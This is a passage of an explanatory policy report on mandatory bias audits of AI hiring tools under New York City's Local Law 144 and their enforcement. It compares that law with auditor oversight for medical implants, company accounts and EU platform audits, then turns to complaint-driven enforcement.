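New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city adopted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and has applied it since July 2023. The law requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Researchers have analysed the published audits and state officials have tested the complaint line, so this is the best-documented case of mandatory AI audits.

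### What employers must do

Employers have three duties under the law, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They must get a bias audit of the tool each year, post a summary of the audit on their website, and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool and what it assesses. The notice to candidates must also explain how to request a different selection process. But Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that employers need not offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

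These duties fall on the employer because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors often lack direct access to the model and its training data. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer can choose and pay the auditor. That arrangement produced many false passes in Gujarat.

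Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues calculate that one violation could cost up to $547,500 a year, though the law does not say whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. If an audit costs $40,000, as in the earlier cost calculation, an employer that cared only about money would buy one when it put the chance of that maximum fine above about 7%. Job applicants cannot sue under this law.

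### A ratio without a pass mark

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

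Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men obeys the law as long as it publishes the result and notifies candidates. Other bodies, such as the EEOC and the city's Commission on Human Rights, assess whether the tool discriminates illegally. The law's supporters expected publication to let applicants avoid employers with poor results and to give employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

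Publishing a low ratio could also help someone bring a discrimination case against the employer. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish. A lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fine, so an employer that suspects a bad result has a financial reason not to measure it.

The prescribed calculation can also make a tool look fairer than it is in use. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. The CV-ranking tool puts 6% of men and 3.5% of women in the top 500, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 54% of men and 44% of women would score above the median. The employer would publish a ratio of 0.81, although scoring above the median is not enough to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and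 recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores.

### How employers can fall outside the law

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP's rules interpret that phrase narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

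Under this definition, the same software can be covered at one employer and exempt at another. If an employer opens only the 500 highest-scoring CVs, its CV tool is probably covered. A second employer might give the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, and conclude that the law does not apply. The same flaw could harm applicants at both employers, but they can't see how much weight either employer gives the score. The law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion.

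About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study cannot establish that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool. It might be unaware of the law, believe its tool is exempt, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it has kept private or posted where the students could not find it. Employers whose notices were missing may send them by email or post. Only some of these explanations are lawful, and an outsider can't tell which applies.

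Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell from the absence of an audit whether an employer is obeying the law. Researchers can therefore calculate the share of employers that show they comply, but not the share that break the law. The term would apply even if every employer without a public audit had a valid reason for not posting one.

Null compliance makes the published results hard to interpret too. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the students' search produced 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. Hiring tools might be that fair, or employers with poor results may have declared their tools exempt or accepted the small risk of a fine, leaving mostly favourable audits in public.

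### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues made the most thorough search for audits. Over 18 months from July 2023, they spent hundreds of hours looking through employers' and auditors' websites, using search engines and comparing lists with other researchers. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

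The researchers found 44 reports, published by 31 organisations up to early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit, although almost all of them use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the legal definition, and some of the companies may not hire in New York. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

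Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger audits. The team released its data and code, so others can check the counts.

Just over half of the audits, 53%, had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The 13 earlier reports had about 30 ratios each, so even if only 4% of ratios are low, an average report will include one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

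In a few reports, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if auditors compare every group with the most selected one, as the law's definition requires. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison. The law lets auditors leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they often did so for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

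#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out for this reason, but not how those applicants fared.

A small gap in the data can change a favourable result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 20, it advanced 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If it advanced all 20, the ratio rises to 1.08, and men become the less favoured group.

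Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every group whose audit gave enough information. For 70% of the ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group they were examining. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 10 of the 20 would then be women, and rejecting all 10 would lower the ratio only to 0.82.

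Both figures measure how many of the published ratios could mask a disparity, not how many tools discriminate. The 28% figure is more plausible because one group is unlikely to account for every missing answer. An auditor could narrow the range with little extra work by reporting how often the tool selected applicants of unknown race or sex. If it selected 9 of the 20 in the example, the worst case for women would be that all 20 were women. Their selection rate would then be 54 of 120, or 45%, and the impact ratio would still be 0.9.

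#### Invented and pooled applicants

Auditors may use test data if there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the rest were unclear. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another report the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Neither seems able to show how a tool treats real people.

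Real data can also mislead, because the law allows auditors to pool applicants from several employers and jobs. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, for an impact ratio of 0.6. At another, it advances 40 of 100 men and 56 of 100 women. The pooled rates are 45% and 43%, so both employers could publish a reassuring ratio of 0.96. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Pooling different roles is one way this could happen.

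An employer can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers with many identical results for what seemed to be the same tools, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from any one employer. Pooling employers' data is legal and can be sensible when each has few applicants. But the results show a tool's average effect across employers, so an applicant cannot learn from them how it works at the company that rejected her.

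Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

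#### The auditors' own experience

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law for their paper *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the room for interpretation would let dishonest companies pick favourable data or comply in ways that defeated the law's purpose. Groves and colleagues traced some of the gaps to industry lobbying while the city was writing the rules, which affected the definition of a covered tool and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits.

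Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the published audits support the complaint about unclear rules, since auditors disagreed even on which group to use for comparison. More honest auditors would not fix the unclear rules or the median calculation, which auditors must use even if it gives a misleading picture of the employer's decisions.

### Two complaints in two years

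In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits the state's public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three in four calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the count as 9 of 12, a sample so small that the true share of misdirected calls could be anywhere from under half to nearly all. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.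 The online instructions did not explain how to complain about a hiring tool either.

Six months before the review came out, DCWP's commissioner had told the City Council that the agency had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, also said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. When the Comptroller criticised it, DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Two complaints tell an agency very little, however, if the city's helpline sends most callers elsewhere. And even with a perfect helpline, applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know is covered. (Regulators in other fields have better evidence on who complains and who stays silent.)

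DCWP had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for more than one of them. DCWP had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, although it could have asked that office for help.

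The 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell University and the ACLU, so all of them had at least posted an audit. The lists left out employers that had posted nothing, so the figure of 17 does not indicate how many of those employers were breaking the law. But through a modest proactive inspection of published documents, officials found at least 17 leads in a small group of relatively cooperative companies, while the complaint system had produced two complaints from the entire city.

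Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so stricter enforcement would benefit their employer. Their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

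### The agency's response in 2026

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, staff training, and closer reviews of published audits with help from the technology office. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations.

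DCWP was prepared to handle complaints better, but it would still depend on them. It declined to study why it received so few, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might review some of them.

A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office soon afterwards and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP's commissioner. In May, Levine told the City Council that the agency had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). The agency planned to use the first of the new posts to carry out major new laws, so they may not help enforce the hiring law, which dates from 2021.

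WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, reports that DCWP has also gained a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations that rely on data. The firm counts algorithmic decisions among the new commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Those could include Local Law 144, but the city can also use its broad consumer protection laws against technology companies.

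A City Council bill, which Hoodline reported on in May, would create an office to take complaints about unlawful uses of AI through an online portal and refer them to other agencies. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Neither measure would change the definition of a covered tool or set a minimum impact ratio.

There is no clear sign that DCWP has fined anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller's office described enforcement actions as rare. In May 2026 Levine listed settlements and lawsuits involving delivery apps, fast-food restaurants, employment agencies and a car dealer, but none under the hiring law. A small or unpublicised fine could be missing from these accounts, but fines that employers never hear about would do little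 to deter them, so the law's deterrent effect has probably been weak so far.

### Fixing one fault at a time

The audits, the legal definition and the complaint channel each failed in a different way, so fixing one would not fix the others. Suppose the employer using the CV tool is in New York and the city fixes only the helpline. A rejected woman's call would reach DCWP, and she could report that she received no notice or that the employer has posted no audit. But the employer may say that its tool is exempt, and if it has posted a ratio of 0.81, she has nothing to report under this law.

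Under a broader definition, employers would publish many more audits, and a missing audit would be evidence of a breach. But the audits would be no better, and the employer could still publish a ratio of 0.81 for a tool that selects women at 0.58 times the rate of men. If the city instead required auditors to use each employer's own applicants and actual cut-off, an honest audit would show the 0.58, but the employer might then decide that the tool was exempt.

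Even with all three repairs, the employer could publish 0.58 and keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark. The woman would at least have evidence for a discrimination case.

New York's experience is weak evidence against certification before use, because no auditor there could keep a tool off the market and no public body chose the auditors or repeated their measurements. It is also weak evidence against complaint-driven enforcement by a capable regulator, because the agency had no expertise in the subject, most test calls were misrouted, and complaints under this law concerned missing audits and notices more than discrimination.

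Nobody has measured whether employers in the city discriminate less than they did before July 2023. Wright and colleagues think researchers cannot tell from the published audits, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. To find out, the city would need selection rates from employers that did and did not publish audits, ideally including rates from before the law took effect.

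## The record of private certification in other regulated fields

Some other fields have stricter rules for private auditing than New York does. The EU bans the sale of medical implants that lack an outside certificate, and since 2003 a US regulator has inspected the work of company auditors. The EU also requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and these audits cover the AI that decides what each user sees.

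### A certified implant full of industrial silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. EU law placed these implants in its highest risk class, so PIP needed a certificate from a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) notes that PIP itself commissioned the notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's design file, which described medical-grade silicone, and audited the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but never examined the business records or had an implant tested. According to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017), it emerged in 2010 that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone. Its founder admitted that he had ordered staff to hide this from the inspectors.

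The fraud was discovered because surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. The French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation the same month and could not compensate its victims, so many of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

The courts disagreed about whether a certifier is liable to patients. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims, whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. German courts rejected similar claims, including one from Elisabeth Schmitt, who argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. The law firm CMS (2017) reports that a court in Frankenthal found that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duty of care. An appeal court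 agreed, and Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU Court of Justice what notified bodies have to do.

In February 2017, the EU court confirmed that the notified body's role is to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether patients can claim compensation (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The court also held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It must take all necessary steps only once it has evidence that a device may not comply. This gives patients little protection against a manufacturer that is good at hiding the evidence. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year, but an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

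### Stricter assessors and longer queues

Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case "heavily influenced" the EU's revised rules for medical devices. Under the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, a notified body must check each manufacturer every year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples of the product. Every notified body also had to apply for a new designation, and experts from the Commission and other member states helped assess it.

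The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s. When new rules took effect in May 2021, only 20 had been designated under them. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications for new certificates and received about 2,000. To avoid device shortages, the EU extended the deadline for replacing old certificates from 2024 to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to around 50.

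The new rules address what went wrong at PIP, since a surprise visit or a laboratory test could have revealed the industrial silicone. But many devices stayed on sale under certificates from the old system, which makes it hard to tell whether the stricter checks have made patients safer. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

American law has required outside audits of listed companies since the 1930s. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that used partnerships to keep large debts off its books. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen would have risked both fees by challenging the accounts.

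Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Before Enron, the big accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review just as the scandal was breaking. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects auditors and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. A levy, mostly on those companies, pays for the board. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of directors independent of the company's managers.

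The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. Their most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct.

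Among the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four), the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) puts the 2025 share at 8%. Smaller firms do worse, which brought the rate across all inspected firms to 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

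The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how common poor audits are. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, adds that inspection findings are not meant to assess a firm comprehensively.

### Whether inspection improved audits

The Big Four auditors' results in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) improved in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of so large an improvement occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000, but asks whether the audits got better or the inspections got easier. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* says the results came from a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program". The PCAOB had survived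 an attempt to abolish it, then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant.

Some evidence suggests that more lenient inspections do not fully explain the fall in deficiency rates. Rates began to fall in 2024, before the change of leadership. The other two large firms that the PCAOB reported on alongside the Big Four still had deficiency rates in the 30s in 2025, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. Even so, a deficiency rate depends on the inspector's strictness as well as the auditor's work, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

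A better test compares auditors that face inspection with auditors that do not. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local accounting firms that audited US-listed companies. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to report bad news.

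Firms can also game the inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG partners obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to examine, and staff went back over the working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019. The scheme improved the firm's inspection results without improving audits that were not on the lists.

### Fewer auditors to choose from

Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms, and by 2008 they audited 98% of US listed companies with revenues above $1 billion. Inspection contributed to concentration among small auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The auditors that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients then got more rigorous audits.

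A regulator may hesitate to close a large audit firm when there are only four. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and US prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial. A conviction could have left large companies with three firms to choose from, and some with fewer, because an auditor cannot also sell consulting to a company it audits.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

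The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules on illegal content, advertising, the protection of children and the risks that platforms pose to society. Under Article 37, every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire and pay an independent auditor each year to assess whether it complies. The Act covers recommender systems, the AI that selects posts and videos for each user, so it is the closest working regime to mandatory AI audits. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services subject to these audits in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

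Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. It can work for the same platform for up to ten years. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three of the Big Four (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. For the other two, X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist.

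*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) counts the conclusions in the first 19 reports, published in late 2024. The table shows six platforms and the total for all 19, excluding duties that did not apply.

| Platform (auditor) | Complies | Partly complies | Does not comply | No conclusion: Commission investigating | No conclusion: other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
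| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AliExpress (KPMG) | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| All 19 platforms | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

In the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audits, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on 110 of 1,305 duties, or about 8%. They found outright non-compliance in about 3% of the cases where they did reach one. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives a non-compliance rate of 11% for the same round. The audit reports were apparently so inconsistent that careful readings produced different counts of the duties platforms had failed.

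By KPMG's count, the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% in the second round of audits under the Digital Services Act. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. Nineteen of the 23 platforms still received a negative opinion overall, according to KPMG's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). As of December 2025, Temu and XNXX had not published reports that were due.

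### What researchers found in the reports

The auditors chose to give no conclusion on 53 duties because the Commission was investigating. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had advised its members often to give no opinion on a duty under investigation, since the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis for this in Article 37 and thinks an audit would be most useful for these duties. The law, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, does allow an auditor to leave something out if it explains why. But the auditors' explanation would excuse them from judging any platform already under suspicion.

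Platforms also helped to set the standard they had to meet. EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the legal text as its criterion and added Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle some user complaints without undue delay, which Meta defined as 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

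Auditors did little testing of the AI. In its report on YouTube, EY said it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They blame techniques borrowed from financial auditing. Those techniques establish that a procedure exists and worked on the day of the check, but a recommender system changes its behaviour with each user.

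Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the system shows them. In an earlier study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's documentation would probably have accepted that explanation.

The audits did have some value. Zornetta notes that they found material errors in the transparency reports of nearly every platform, and Deloitte concluded that Booking.com was breaching 17 of its duties. Outsiders also learned from the audits how companies interpret vague legal terms. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called the first reports, together with the companies' own risk assessments, the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms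 so far.

### How the audits compared with the Commission's findings

X is the best case for comparison because FTI gave opinions, against the industry group's advice, on duties that the Commission was investigating. FTI found that X had not properly assessed the risks from its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. The Commission was still investigating those duties in December 2025, so it had neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's findings.

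The Commission disagreed with the audit on other duties. FTI concluded that X gave outside researchers proper access to its public data, but the Commission decided in December 2025 that X did not, and fined it €120 million for this and two other breaches (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

One of the other breaches concerned X's public archive of advertisements. X cited its audit in its defence, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) relied partly on evidence from a researcher who had collected the advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France. The researcher searched the archive for a random sample of 250 and found only 58% of them. The third breach was the misleading use of blue "verified" badges.

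X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk and replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belonged to the industry group. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. This looks like auditor shopping, although Albert points out that the law does not require a platform to keep its auditor. Only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds. It seems to have moved in the opposite direction, to FTI, since Zornetta cites a December 2025 FTI audit of the platform.

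The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products and Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. It had opened all three investigations before the companies' first audit reports appeared, so it did not need the audits to identify what to investigate. KPMG gave no conclusion on 19 of AliExpress's duties because the company was under investigation.

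An auditor can still resist a client. Pornhub refuses to verify the age of all its visitors, although EU officials have called for it. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI, Pornhub's auditor, rejected the company's reasons and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

### Where certification has worked

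Histories of certification tend to focus on scandals. PIP was one of thousands of manufacturers with certificates, and a notified body that persuades a company to drop a dangerous design rarely makes the news. Histories also miss some failures, because a wrongly granted pass stays hidden unless something else exposes it. Routine inspections give a fairer picture because they include audits that never caused trouble. In 2025 the PCAOB found no Part I.A deficiency in 92% of the Big Four audits it examined, although the audited companies were mostly large and well organised.

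Company auditing has the best record of the three fields and is the only one in which a public body regularly re-examines the auditors' work. The client pays, as it does for implants and platforms, so an audit paid for by the client can still be reliable if the auditor expects someone else to check it. The experiments in Gujarat also combined back-checks with other changes. No public body routinely repeats the platform audits, and the Commission mostly found their mistakes through investigations it was already conducting.

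Auditors also do better with evidence the client has not prepared for them, such as PIP's invoices, an implant taken from a hospital shelf or the advertisements shown to French users. For the CV-ranking tool, the equivalent would be the scores an employer had already received. Without such evidence, even an honest and competent auditor may confirm only that the client's paperwork is consistent.

Accounting standards define what counts as a correct figure, and someone other than the client writes them. Laboratories can likewise test whether silicone is medical grade. Platform auditors had no such standard or test for whether a company had reduced risks to public debate, so they checked instead whether it had a procedure. Audits of AI will probably be most reliable for properties that an outsider can define and measure in advance, such as an impact ratio at a stated cut-off.

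A bad result must also have consequences for the client. A company cannot sell an implant without a certificate, but a platform that receives a negative opinion can publish its reasons for ignoring the auditor's advice, as X did, and keep operating. Auditors must face consequences for poor work too, which is difficult to arrange when there are too few others to replace them.

Strict rules for auditors tend to reduce their number. When the EU tightened its requirements for medical device assessors, it had to let old certificates run years longer than planned. Similarly, it delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the arrangements for conformity assessment were not ready in time.

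## The record of regulators that act on complaints

Complaint-driven enforcement can do without a profession of auditors, but it depends on complaints. Few victims complain, and those who do are not a representative sample.

### Who complains

Some of the best evidence comes from American labour law. In 2005 David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared complaints under the federal pay and workplace safety laws with how well each industry complied. They estimated that for every complaint about overtime pay, employers underpaid about 130 workers for overtime. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers the same two laws, finds that complaint rates vary widely between industries and that actual compliance explains relatively little of the variation. An agency that relies on complaints may therefore send too few inspectors to the industries with the most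 violations.

Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed American retail and food service workers. Employers had broken labour standards for 38% of them. About a quarter of those workers complained to someone, usually a manager, but only 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. Many feared retaliation. Complaints to government were eight times as common among unionised workers, though workplaces with unions may differ in other ways.

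A regulator may need only one complaint per employer, so enforcement can work better than a complaint rate of 1.4% suggests. If workers decided independently whether to complain, an employer that underpaid 50 people would have about a 51% chance of drawing at least one complaint, while an employer that underpaid five would have a 7% chance. About 60 women lost a place because of the CV-ranking tool's flaw. If all of them knew about the flaw and complained at the same rate, the chance of at least one complaint would be about 57%. However, unlike workers who can check their payslips, these women cannot compare their scores with anyone else's.

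Complaints can also mislead a regulator about who is harmed most. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, the economist Devesh Raval used nine law enforcement cases to compare each company's victims with the people who had complained about it. Relative to their rate of victimisation, people in heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain and those in heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely, according to Consumer Action's *New report* (2018). Yet in a later study of millions of complaints, Raval found more complaints per head in heavily Black areas. Both findings can be true if those areas have many more victims. A regulator that looked only at complaints per head would conclude that Black consumers were well represented.

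The subject of complaints also varies by area. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract* covers nearly a million complaints to that US regulator. Complaints from wealthier and whiter areas were more often about taking out a loan, while those from poorer areas were more often about credit reports, identity theft and overdue debts. A regulator looking for biased lending software may therefore receive relatively few complaints about loan decisions from the places where bias would do the most harm.

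Another obstacle is that rejected applicants and borrowers rarely know what part an AI system played. A rejection email reads the same whether a recruiter or a program made the decision. American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit, but a person or a program could have refused it for "insufficient income". The company may also have bought the score it used from a supplier the applicant has never heard of.

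### Europe's data protection authorities

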